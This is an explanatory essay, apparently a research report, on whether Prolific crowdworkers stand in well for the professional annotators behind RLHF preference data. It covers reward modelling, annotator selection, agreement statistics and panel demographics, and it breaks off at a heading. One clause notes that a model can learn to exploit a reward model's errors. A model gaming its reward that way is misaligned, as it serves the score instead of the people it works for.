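# How well Prolific crowdworkers represent the professional annotators who produce AI preference data

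## What are preference data, and what would make a Prolific sample representative?

Preference data are records of which of two or more model responses a person judged better, sometimes with a rating or a written reason. Companies that build large language models use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give more of the kinds of response people have favoured. Most of the people who supply these judgments for commercial models are professional annotators, meaning people of any skill level who are paid to label data under project guidelines and review. They are usually contractors of a vendor such as Scale AI or Surge AI.

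Academic researchers who study preference judgments can rarely recruit the professional annotators who produce them for AI companies. They often use Prolific instead, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies and labelling tasks, and draw conclusions from the results about why commercial models behave as they do. This practice still matters, although language models now produce many of the judgments once made by people. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that model-generated preference data perform comparably to human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

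### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. A model that already follows instructions generates two responses. Response A is a page with headings and numbered steps, and response B is two sentences of advice. An annotator reads both and picks one. In some interfaces, the annotator also rates how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points in early work, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced this rating to a plain choice before training on it. The choice records only which response this annotator thought was better, and both may be wrong.

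The developer next fits a reward model, which is typically a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, or score, for a prompt and response. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. It is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the reward model until the average penalty over all comparisons is low.

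Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of this procedure that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To save time, they had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, they had only one annotator label each comparison in most cases. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, since a model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

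### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry equation has a score for each response but no term for the person choosing. A developer who fits it to pooled data therefore treats all annotators as interchangeable, with the same underlying scores and the same amount of random error. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states this assumption and tests variants that relax it. One variant multiplies the score gap by a reliability figure for each annotator. An annotator with reliability near zero chooses at random, while one with high reliability almost always picks the higher-scoring response. This variant still assumes that annotators with positive reliability share one ranking and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so it cannot represent one of them preferring short answers and another preferring long ones.

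When tastes do differ, the fitted scores depend on who was in the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives across all annotators. In their example, the developer of a college-admissions chatbot asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content. If 80% choose the other content, the Bradley-Terry gap in its favour is the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4 points, however badly the remaining 20% need the grant. If the pool were split evenly between the two groups, and each group chose as before, the gap between the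 same two responses would be zero.

A larger dataset does not solve this problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes this point about single-reward models in general, including methods such as direct preference optimization, which train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. An analyst also cannot infer the mix of tastes behind pairwise choices from those choices alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that this would require rankings of at least three responses. Outsiders therefore have to learn the composition of the annotator pool from another source.

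### Why researchers use Prolific, and what they infer

Outsiders can learn little about the annotator pool. Developers buy much of their preference data from vendors. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and that the default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the resulting data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Developers' statements about the workers tend to be brief. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Anthropic saying it "works with several data work platforms".

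Any researcher with a modest budget can use Prolific and control who is recruited. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studied text labelling rather than preferences, used typical criteria. Its workers were in the United States or Britain, spoke English as a first language, and had some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%. They were paid $12 an hour. The researcher can also randomise what each worker sees, which is impossible with a vendor's finished dataset.

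Researchers who run such studies usually make more inferences than they spell out. Suppose Prolific workers choose the longer of two answers more often than not. The researcher concludes that annotators working for developers do the same, that reward models have therefore learned to score length highly, and that released models are wordy as a result. The experiment is direct evidence only about the Prolific workers. The researcher has not observed the developers' annotators and has usually not seen the rules they work under.

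### Representativeness belongs to a result

It is more useful to ask how representative a panel is for a particular finding than whether it is representative overall. Representativeness is the degree to which a result measured in the sample would also be found in the target population, the group the study is about, under that group's own working conditions.

Suppose Prolific workers pick the longer answer 70% of the time and professional annotators pick it 58% of the time. The Prolific sample then overstates how often annotators prefer longer answers, but correctly shows that they do. A paper claiming that human feedback favours long answers would still be correct. A paper that used the Prolific choices to estimate how strongly a commercial reward model favours long answers would greatly overestimate the effect, because the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85 points for Prolific workers and 0.32 for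 professionals. If the figures were instead 55% and 45%, the two groups would be closer together, but the sample would wrongly show that annotators prefer longer answers.

A sample that matches the annotators on age, sex and country can therefore still mislead, and one that differs from them on all three can give the right answer to a given question. The clause about working conditions is there because the same person may judge differently in a different job. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of their own annotators that the preferences they collected depended on the instructions, on the fact that this was paid work, and on who was giving the instructions. A Prolific worker with the same background as a vendor's contractor but none of the contractor's guidelines matches only part of that. (The formal conditions for carrying a result from one group to another come later.)

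### Whom annotators stand for

So far the target population has been the annotators themselves. That is the right target for some questions, such as why an existing model is wordy, because answering them requires knowing about the people whose choices trained the model. But developers intend annotators' choices to stand for something else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator can play.

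In the role he calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. His main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and selected annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels. In this role, an annotator who disagrees with a designer is wrong. The population whose judgment counts is the design team, and uninstructed Prolific workers are a poor substitute for the annotators the team has selected and instructed.

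Annotators can also supply evidence, in which case the target depends on what the evidence is about. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so the annotators should be people who know the answer. According to Coyne, whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the annotators should be either a cross-section of that community or unusually good at judging its views. He classifies Anthropic's early work as collecting evidence because its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement.

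The last role is authority. Annotators might act as a kind of small legislature, deciding questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard gives an answer, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Coyne thinks they could have that authority only if they were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions. Prolific workers don't meet either condition just by signing up, though a carefully balanced sample of them might still be used to estimate what the public would say.

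A Prolific sample may therefore be a poor stand-in for annotators but a better one for users. Screening for agreement with the designers makes sense under extension, but it removes people whose dissent would help show what the wider community thinks. Coyne regards a project that does this while claiming to measure community standards as self-defeating. If Prolific workers and a vendor's annotators disagree about which reply is more tactful, that is evidence against using the Prolific study to describe how the model was trained. It may equally be evidence against using the annotators as a guide to what users want. Which interpretation applies depends on the research question, and a single project can have several.

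### Agreement, and when it measures accuracy

Researchers often judge the quality of a pool by inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often two annotators give the same judgment on the same item. Raw agreement flatters, because two people tossing coins over pairs of responses would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

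Expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. With 73% observed agreement and 50% expected, kappa is 0.46. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter" and both annotators choose "longer" 80% of the time, chance alone would produce 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 73% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.16.

Agreement between raters is an unreliable measure of their accuracy, although accuracy can be calculated from it under simple assumptions. If each pair has a correct label, two raters each find it with probability p, and their errors are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then implies a p of about 0.755, and 73% implies about 0.84, assuming the raters are right more often than wrong (the equation also has a solution below one half). Ouyang and colleagues' annotators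 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that they were right on roughly five comparisons in six. A second group from the same vendors, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which implies a p of 0.87. By this calculation the unscreened group was more accurate, but few people would conclude that screening made annotators worse.

Calculating accuracy from agreement can give the wrong answer even where correct labels exist. Raters who share a bad habit, such as always picking the more confident answer, will often agree on wrong labels. Uneven difficulty also distorts the estimate. If half the items are obvious and raters guess on the other half, they agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. And if one of the two raters is a designer whose judgment defines the correct label, as under extension, the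 other rater's accuracy is just their rate of agreement with the designer, so 63% agreement means 63% accuracy.

p has no meaning where no correct label exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement is mostly random error only if annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good and a plainly bad response probably meet these conditions. Others do not, because one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading with perfect consistency. Coyne advises against using agreement to validate the data in such cases, because annotators who represent a divided public should disagree.

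Differing preferences and random errors can produce the same agreement rate. If 84% of a population firmly prefers concise answers and 16% firmly prefers detailed ones, two people drawn at random will agree 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if there were one right answer and each person independently missed it 16% of the time. Similar agreement rates within two pools are therefore weak evidence that the pools are alike. If 84% of Prolific workers preferred the concise answers and 84% of professional annotators preferred the detailed ones, agreement would be 73% within each pool but only 27% between a worker from one and a worker from the other.

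## Who produces preference data for AI developers?

The two fullest accounts of a preference-data workforce date from 2022. OpenAI described the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, and Anthropic described the workers who chatted with early versions of its assistant and chose between its replies. Both accounts describe past workforces, and the companies may hire differently now. The accounts are still worth examining closely because many of the figures published since come from vendors, which have an interest in presenting their workers favourably.

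### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Scale AI and through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They wanted contractors who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and they tested candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning ones likely to cause strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers added this last question because, for legal reasons, they could not hire by demographic group. (A researcher using Prolific can simply filter for one.)

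The final choice was partly subjective. The soft cut-off for agreement mentioned earlier applied to the first two tests, and the third had a soft cut-off at a score of six. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many candidates they turned down. They kept the team small so that they could talk to its members, who did the work full-time.

These contractors were generalists. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story. Others asked for ideas, summaries, rewrites or answers to questions. Contractors were generally told to skip prompts that required knowledge they lacked, although some used a translation service for simple prompts in foreign languages.

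Only 19 people answered the voluntary survey about their backgrounds. The published percentages for nationality fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Just over half of the 19 described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. The table has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose Southeast Asian. About three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and nobody had a doctorate.

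If 18 of 40 contractors gave their nationality, any number of the other 22 could have been American, so the American share of the team was between 8% and 63%. The researchers, who presumably knew more about their team than the survey recorded, described it as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. That description is more informative than the survey percentages, but too vague to use for building a matching sample.

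The researchers checked whether their reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular individuals. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on four groups' choices and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The model predicted 69.6% of choices by people whose data it had not trained on, against 72.4% for people whose data it had. But all five groups came from a single hired team, so the experiment didn't measure how well the model would have predicted the choices of people who failed the screening test or never applied.

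### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls its annotators crowdworkers. Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks where academic researchers have long recruited study participants. Anthropic invited workers in the United States who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. The researchers had also tried workers without the qualification and workers abroad, and judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison. Their other source was Upwork, which OpenAI also used.

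Anthropic's researchers chose workers by reading samples of their conversations with the model, without first testing their preference judgments. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good at choosing between the model's replies. They concentrated on the 20 or so most active workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. They vetted the Upwork hires in a similar way. This left around 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, who regularly received high-priority tasks and heard from the researchers daily on Slack. A second group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke harmful replies and then picking the more harmful of the two.

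Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs of replies and found average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's project. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's rate of about 73% was agreement between contractors, and on different conversations. The researchers also suspected that their 320 pairs were unrepresentative. On the same pairs, the largest model trained to predict crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because a model fitted to many people's choices averages out their individual mistakes.

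Anthropic surveyed both groups and got answers from 28 select workers and 115 general workers. The select workers were younger, with 46% under 35 compared with 25% of the general workers. They were somewhat more likely to have a degree (71% versus 64%) and less likely to be white (68% versus 82%). Women made up 46% of the select workers and 52% of the general workers. The survey results don't include nationality. Almost all the select workers must have replied, but the general group's total size and response rate are unknown.

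The survey counts each worker once, but a few workers supplied most of the judgments that a reward model learns from. If 20 workers produce 80% of a dataset and another 100 produce the rest, each of the 20 supplies 4% of the judgments and each of the 100 supplies 0.2%, so one busy worker has as much influence as 20 occasional ones. The tastes of two or three heavy contributors could then matter more than the racial or educational make-up of everyone else. Work was unevenly divided even within Anthropic's select group, where Mechanical Turk workers were only about half of the members but usually produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a given week, because they chose to do more tasks and their pay per task rewarded quick conversations.

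Anthropic's early workforce also shows that "professional annotator" and "crowdworker" were never fully separate categories. The select workers were professional annotators in the sense used here, because an AI developer paid them to label data under project instructions and reviewed their work. About half of them were also Mechanical Turk workers, who could have taken part in an academic study on the same day. They differed from other Turk workers partly because of how they were selected and partly because they then had steady work, detailed instructions and daily contact with the researchers. A study that compares crowdworkers with professionals may therefore be comparing similar people who are managed differently. The overlap continues, since Prolific also supplies annotators to AI developers, as the next section describes.

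### Vendors in 2025 and 2026

*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study Scale AI paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to carry out, names Scale AI, Surge AI, Appen, Labelbox and CogitoTech among the firms that work closely with leading AI companies. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI as the main customers for annotation of generative models.

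Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, after adjusting for those who worked on several platforms, in addition to 9,000 people in full-time jobs. It extrapolated from Scale AI's data to the whole market. The total includes people who label medical scans or road scenes for self-driving cars, so it is an upper limit on the number who produced preference data, possibly far above the actual number. If the same person can work for two vendors, and each vendor serves several developers, the developers of rival models may draw on some of the same annotators.

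Developers now tend to say less about their annotators. In 2022 Anthropic published its workers' ages, education and disabilities, but its brief statement about data work platforms, quoted earlier, does not name a platform or give the number of workers. Public datasets can be a little more informative. For HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset released in 2025, NVIDIA used annotators from Scale AI and from Translated, a translation company. Each vendor recruits and tests its own annotators, so a dataset from two vendors can combine the work of people selected in quite different ways.

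### How educated are American annotators?

The Scale AI study also includes the largest survey of annotators' backgrounds. In October 2025, Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of US-based workers on Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI recruits annotators. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. The consultancy analysed 914 responses after removing contradictory, careless and incomplete ones.

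Of these respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of the American workforce. More than 40% had a master's or doctoral degree, compared with 17% of the workforce. Women made up 58% of the sample. About two-thirds described themselves as white, 14% as Asian, 13% as Black and 9% as Hispanic or Latino.

Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of annotators, but it couldn't control who replied, and it gives no response rate. If annotators with degrees were twice as likely to reply as those without, a figure of 84% among respondents would correspond to 72% among everyone emailed. That would still be far above the figure for the workforce as a whole, so American annotators on Outlier are probably unusually well educated, though the exact percentage is less certain.

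Scale AI also had an interest in the results. It sells access to skilled annotators, it was consulted on the questionnaire, and it had to give permission before the study could be published. Its interest matters more for how the results are interpreted than for simple counts, such as how many respondents had degrees. For example, the study emphasises that 94% of respondents were engaged in other professional or academic activities. In the breakdown, that 94% includes stay-at-home parents and full-time carers (10%), retired people (3%), and people whose only other work was freelance and who were looking for a job (16%). Only 23% had a full-time job elsewhere.

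Among Outlier respondents in 2025, 54% spent less than 20 hours a week on annotation and only 9% spent 40 hours or more. The typical respondent fitted the work around something else, as many people on online research panels probably do. OpenAI's contractors in 2022, by contrast, worked full-time for one team.

Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025) gives comparable figures for the vendor's own contributors, but it is a company's account of its own product and states neither a sample size nor a method. It reports that 80% of contributors hold at least a bachelor's degree, but the shares it lists for undergraduate degrees (47%), master's degrees (33%) and doctorates (11%) add up to 91%. The remaining 9% hold associate degrees, high school diplomas or equivalent certificates. The 80% figure most likely leaves out the doctorates by mistake.

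It is also unclear whether the percentages describe everyone who has joined Labelbox's network or only those who have passed an assessment and received work. Labelbox says the network contains millions of experts in more than 70 countries. Those who have received work are the ones who matter for preference data, and they could be a much smaller and differently educated group.

| Workforce | Source | People described | College degree or higher | Under 35 |
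|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contractors | Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 89% | 74% |
| Anthropic select workers | Bai and colleagues | 28 | 71% | 46% |
| Anthropic general workers | Bai and colleagues | 115 | 64% | 25% |
| US annotators on Outlier | Scale AI | 914 | 84% | 31% |
| Labelbox contributors | Labelbox | Not given | 80% as stated, 91% by addition | Not given |

The table shows that graduates were already a majority of the documented workers in 2022, including those on Mechanical Turk, so a degree by itself is a poor way to tell a professional annotator from a crowdworker. The table does not establish a trend, because the groups also differ in country, platform and task, and OpenAI's 89% comes from only 19 respondents. Even if those respondents were a random draw from the pool the company was hiring from, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

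### Experts alongside generalists

Vendors emphasise a change in the kind of qualifications annotators have. Labelbox describes a shift from crowdworkers who tagged images or corrected grammar to people with advanced science degrees, mathematics Olympiad medallists, experienced software engineers and clinicians. It says this is because models now produce work that an ordinary reader can't check. In 2022, OpenAI told annotators to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. That was workable when most customers wanted text that any fluent reader could judge, but it would be a poor way to collect comparisons of mathematical proofs.

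The pay that Labelbox reports is consistent with this account. It says that its domain experts earn an average of $50–75 an hour and that about a fifth of its annotators earn over $90, and it forecasts that the best could earn $150–250 an hour by early 2027. These figures come from a document that ends by inviting readers to apply for the work, and the company has reason to make the pay sound high to applicants and the workforce sound distinguished to customers. Still, it would have little reason to recruit clinicians and engineers at these rates if developers weren't willing to pay for them.

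The Scale AI survey suggests that experts have joined the generalists without replacing them. When Oxford Economics asked respondents where they had contributed most, 21% said language, 18% creative writing and 13% generalist projects. Biology, mathematics, coding and data science together accounted for 17%. Another 18% gave answers outside the listed categories, which could include law or medicine. When asked which skills mattered most, 94% chose attention to detail and 88% the ability to follow complex guidelines, but only 39% chose subject expertise.

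A domain expert is an annotator chosen for a qualification or experience in the subject of the prompt, so having a degree is not enough to make someone a domain expert. Someone with a doctorate in history who compares short stories is a highly educated generalist, as is a surgeon who compares answers about tax law. The survey recorded how many annotators had advanced degrees, but not how often their tasks matched their subjects. Only 39% considered subject expertise important, which may mean that many worked on tasks that were only loosely related to their subjects or did not require subject expertise.

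Vendors' figures may also be a poor guide to who produces preference data because comparing two responses is only one of the tasks that annotators do. Some Outlier respondents mainly wrote rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a model's answer), and others recorded speech. Labelbox says that its experts also write out chains of reasoning and judge whether an automated agent took sensible steps. If a developer hired physicists to write difficult problems with checkable answers, while generalists continued to choose the friendlier of two replies to everyday questions, the workforce as a whole would become much more expert, but the people comparing everyday replies would hardly change. Neither vendor breaks down education by type of task, so it isn't possible to tell how far this has happened.

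### Who is missing from the figures

The most serious omission is annotators outside the United States. Oxford Economics surveyed only people based in the United States. Labelbox reports strong participation from the United Kingdom, Canada, India, the Philippines and Vietnam but gives no numbers by country, so it is unclear whether its American and Filipino contributors have similar qualifications or what share of the work each group does. The omission matters because at least eight of the 18 OpenAI contractors who seem to have given a nationality were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. A reader who generalized from the Outlier survey to all annotators would conclude that they are mostly white Americans, which was not true of respondents from the best documented commercial workforce.

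Unsuccessful applicants are also missing. Knowing how unusual a vendor's annotators are requires comparing applicants who passed its tests with those who failed. If 90% of applicants pass, the workforce is roughly the set of people who wanted the job, but if 5% pass, the test may have selected strongly for something that a list of degrees doesn't reveal, such as agreement with the customer's guidelines. Neither vendor reports a pass rate for its whole workforce. People who passed but never received any tasks are missing too, as are those whom the vendor removed for poor work or who left because of the conditions. Annotators who are content to stay are probably easier to reach with a voluntary email. A union's survey of pay and conditions, discussed later, provides a different view of the work.

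Commercial secrecy accounts for a large part of the gap. Because of the contract terms Lambert describes, outsiders rarely see both a model's preference data and the methods used to collect it. They can't infer much about annotators without seeing their choices, and even when they have some of the data, they can't tell whether an odd pattern came from the annotators or their instructions unless they also know the methods.

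Academic researchers have fewer commercial reasons to withhold such details, but they often leave them out too, so secrecy isn't the whole explanation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) audits how papers at the main conferences in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text) reported human annotation between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period. Researchers often reported where they recruited annotators, how expert the annotators were and how much they labelled. They were much less likely to report annotators' pay, social background and training, how disagreements were settled, or how often annotators agreed.

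The audit covers annotation of every kind, not just preference studies, but it is relevant here because comparing Prolific workers with professional annotators requires a description of both groups. If a paper says only that its workers were "non-experts" from Prolific, a reader doesn't know their countries, training or pay. Even complete information about a vendor's annotators would not fill that gap. The auditors recommend that researchers report these details, along with language proficiency and the written guidelines, for every annotation task in a paper. By that standard, both 2022 papers described their annotators better than much of the later work did, although one had only 19 survey responses.

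### What "professional annotators" covers

Several kinds of professional annotators could contribute to the same company's models. They might include graduates in Dhaka who work full-time on one project and can ask the researchers questions directly, or Americans on Mechanical Turk who hold several conversations an hour with a chatbot. Others might be teachers who spend eight hours a week comparing short stories on Outlier, or doctors who check medical answers at several times the teachers' hourly rate. A developer can change this mixture within a single project. Bai and colleagues warned that their own group of workers had changed during their research, and that its quality had probably improved.

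The mix of annotators can also vary by subject. If a developer sends programming questions to software engineers and household questions to generalists, its reward model reflects different people on different prompts, and no single sample could match them all. The annotators for the question about removing a wine stain from a carpet might be well-educated part-time workers in the United States or English-speaking graduates in Manila, depending on the vendor. A question about the correct dose of a medicine might go to clinicians, and a Prolific sample that closely resembled the vendor's generalists would not represent them.

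## Who works on Prolific, and does the pool overlap with that workforce?

Prolific opened in 2014 and recruited some of its first members with flyers on university campuses. It now serves both researchers who need study participants and AI developers who need annotators. The term "Prolific workers" in a paper may therefore refer to any of several quite different groups.

### Joining the panel and getting work

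According to Prolific, most members hear about the panel by word of mouth, including on social media. They must be at least 18 and live in a supported country. Applicants give some personal details and join a waiting list. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* explains that the company invites people according to which demographic groups and kinds of expertise its customers want, rather than in the order they applied, so the wait can range from hours to months. The panel's make-up therefore depends partly on customer demand. If AI developers ask for more speakers of a language, Prolific has a reason to admit them, and some of those people may later take part in psychology studies.

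Invited applicants have to show that they are real, attentive people. *Prolific in 2025*, an annual review for customers (Sinha, 2025), reports more than 50 identity and behavioural checks and a 55% pass rate. The checks cover identity documents, attention, comprehension and signs of automation, and members must later repeat some of them by video. The pass rate reflects a different kind of selection from OpenAI's screening for agreement, because someone who disagreed completely with the researchers about what makes a good answer could still pass every check of identity and attention.

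New members then fill in a profile, which Prolific uses to match them with studies. A researcher decides who is eligible and how many places to offer, and eligible members can take a place until the study is full. When they submit their work, the researcher approves or rejects it. The share approved becomes the member's approval rate, which other researchers can use to decide whom to admit. Researchers can also have Prolific reject exceptionally fast submissions automatically and give the places to other people. (Payment and rejection as incentives come later.)

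A high approval rate is weak evidence that a member's judgments are their own. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on an online research platform, then matched chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users with the platform's records of 712,930 submissions. Only 1% of submissions were AI-assisted, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those. But researchers almost always paid for assisted work, even when they had forbidden AI use, so excluding people with low approval rates would remove few of the workers responsible.

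Half of the AI-assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as picking an option, which Prolific's free-text detector doesn't examine. Choosing the better of two model responses is a task of this kind. Prolific also checks for automated agents, but neither check covers a person who pastes both responses into a chatbot and clicks the one it chooses. At a rate of 1%, this would hardly change an average, but it could matter in a dataset where a few people supply most of the judgments.

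### Four samples that papers call "Prolific"

The default sample consists of whoever takes the places first, so it favours members who check the site often. Sinha reports that members spent more than eight million hours on studies and tasks in 2025. The active pool was around 200,000 people at the turn of the year, judging by growth figures the company released later, so the average was roughly 40 hours per person. Someone who works on Prolific every day does many times that and is much more likely to appear in any given default sample.

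Prolific builds census-matched samples by filling quotas so that participants resemble a national population on characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Since September 2025 it has also offered samples balanced by region within the United States and Britain (Haycraft Mee, 2025, *What's New*). *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, used a nationally representative sample of 503 people in Britain. It found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or a machine.

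Quotas correct only for the characteristics they cover. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, cites evidence that crowdworkers spend more time at home and more time alone than other people. A census-matched sample may contain the right number of 60-year-olds, but all of them joined an online panel, and they may have used chatbots more than most people their age. That could affect how often they have encountered a chatbot without realizing it and which style of answer they like.

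A filtered sample includes only members with particular profile answers or work records. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether people notice when a model corrects a false statement, using 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. The English speakers had to have English as their first language, live in the United States, and have an approval rate above 95% and at least ten earlier submissions. The German and Chinese speakers had to meet the same requirements for their own languages, but could live in any country.

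The groups turned out to differ in a respect the researchers had not filtered on. The Chinese speakers were the most educated on average and the English speakers the least. In preliminary experiments the researchers tried to balance the samples, but there were too few Chinese speakers on Prolific for this to work at scale. A comparison of the three groups therefore mixes language with education. The minimum of ten submissions has its own effect, since it removes newcomers and leaves people who are used to online tasks. (Older papers call such criteria "screeners"; Prolific renamed them "filters" in 2026 and now uses "screener" for a short qualifying study.)

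Prolific also maintains two specialist pools, which researchers reach through a separate part of its menu. One consists of domain experts, and by the summer of 2026 it included more than 700 doctors, whose licences Prolific checks against official registers, according to *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026). The other consists of "AI taskers", who have passed tests in skills such as fact-checking. This pool includes most of the people a study of preference data would want. In March 2026, *What's New* (Sinha, 2026) advertised more than 1,500 specialists in "comparative reasoning", who assess the quality of model outputs and explain their assessments.

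Because Prolific has specialist pools as well as a default sample, "recruited on Prolific" is an ambiguous description of a study's participants. Two hundred people from the default sample and 200 comparative-reasoning specialists could disagree about the same pair of responses, and a reader who didn't know that the two studies used different pools might conclude that Prolific data were unreliable.

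### Size, countries, age and education

The panel is growing so fast that descriptions of it soon go out of date. In March 2026, Sinha reported more than 220,000 active participants. In April, Osbourne (2026) reported in *What's New* that more than 245,000 people had been active in the previous 90 days. Prolific's *What's New* for May put the count above 290,000 and reported that the number of participants in Brazil had risen more than sixfold since about January. By the summer the total was over 330,000. If the March figure used the same definition of "active", at least a third of the people active in the summer had not been active in March. Two studies with identical filters, run six months apart, could have drawn on noticeably different people.

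Prolific's help page for researchers lists 37 countries where participants can live. Most belong to the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, and the others are Brazil, Croatia and South Africa. In April 2026 Prolific added five more countries but named only two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. India, the Philippines and Bangladesh are not on the list, though their citizens can join if they live in a listed country.

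Country is the clearest known difference between Prolific's pool and the OpenAI team of 2022. Of the 18 contractors whose nationalities were recorded in that team's survey, only five (three Americans, a Brazilian and a Canadian) were nationals of countries Prolific supports. The other 13 could have joined Prolific only if they lived in one of those countries. Researchers can't correct for this with filters, because filters only select from people already on the panel. Vendors recruit much more widely. Scale AI claims in *Expert AI Training Data* to have experts in more than 120 countries, about three times as many as Prolific supports, though this is a sales claim and doesn't show where most of the work is done. Prolific's country restrictions are also largely not a problem for representing workforces based in the United States, such as the annotators in the Outlier survey.

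Age and education are harder to compare. Prolific publishes its minimum age, but its help pages and 2026 bulletins don't give a general breakdown of the panel by age or degree. Customers can look up the composition of groups they have put together. Eckman and colleagues report that crowdworkers in general are younger, better educated and poorer than the wider population. If that holds for Prolific, its members may resemble American annotators on Outlier more than the American public, since both groups would include an unusually high share of graduates. But this indicates only the direction of the difference, not its size, and crowdworkers on other platforms may differ from those on Prolific.

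The missing age figures matter because age seems to affect which models people prefer. In HUMAINE, Prolific's public ranking of models, nearly 27,000 people from 22 demographic groups chatted with 29 models and compared them. Sinha reports that age was the largest source of disagreement. Suppose people under 35 favour model A over model B by 60% to 40%, and older people favour B by the same margin. A sample that is 70% under 35 would put A ahead by 54% to 46%, while one that is 31% under 35, the figure for Outlier respondents, would put B ahead by about the same amount. A researcher could correct for this by weighting the answers, but would need to record participants' ages and find out the annotators' ages.

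### PRISM, a deliberately broad sample

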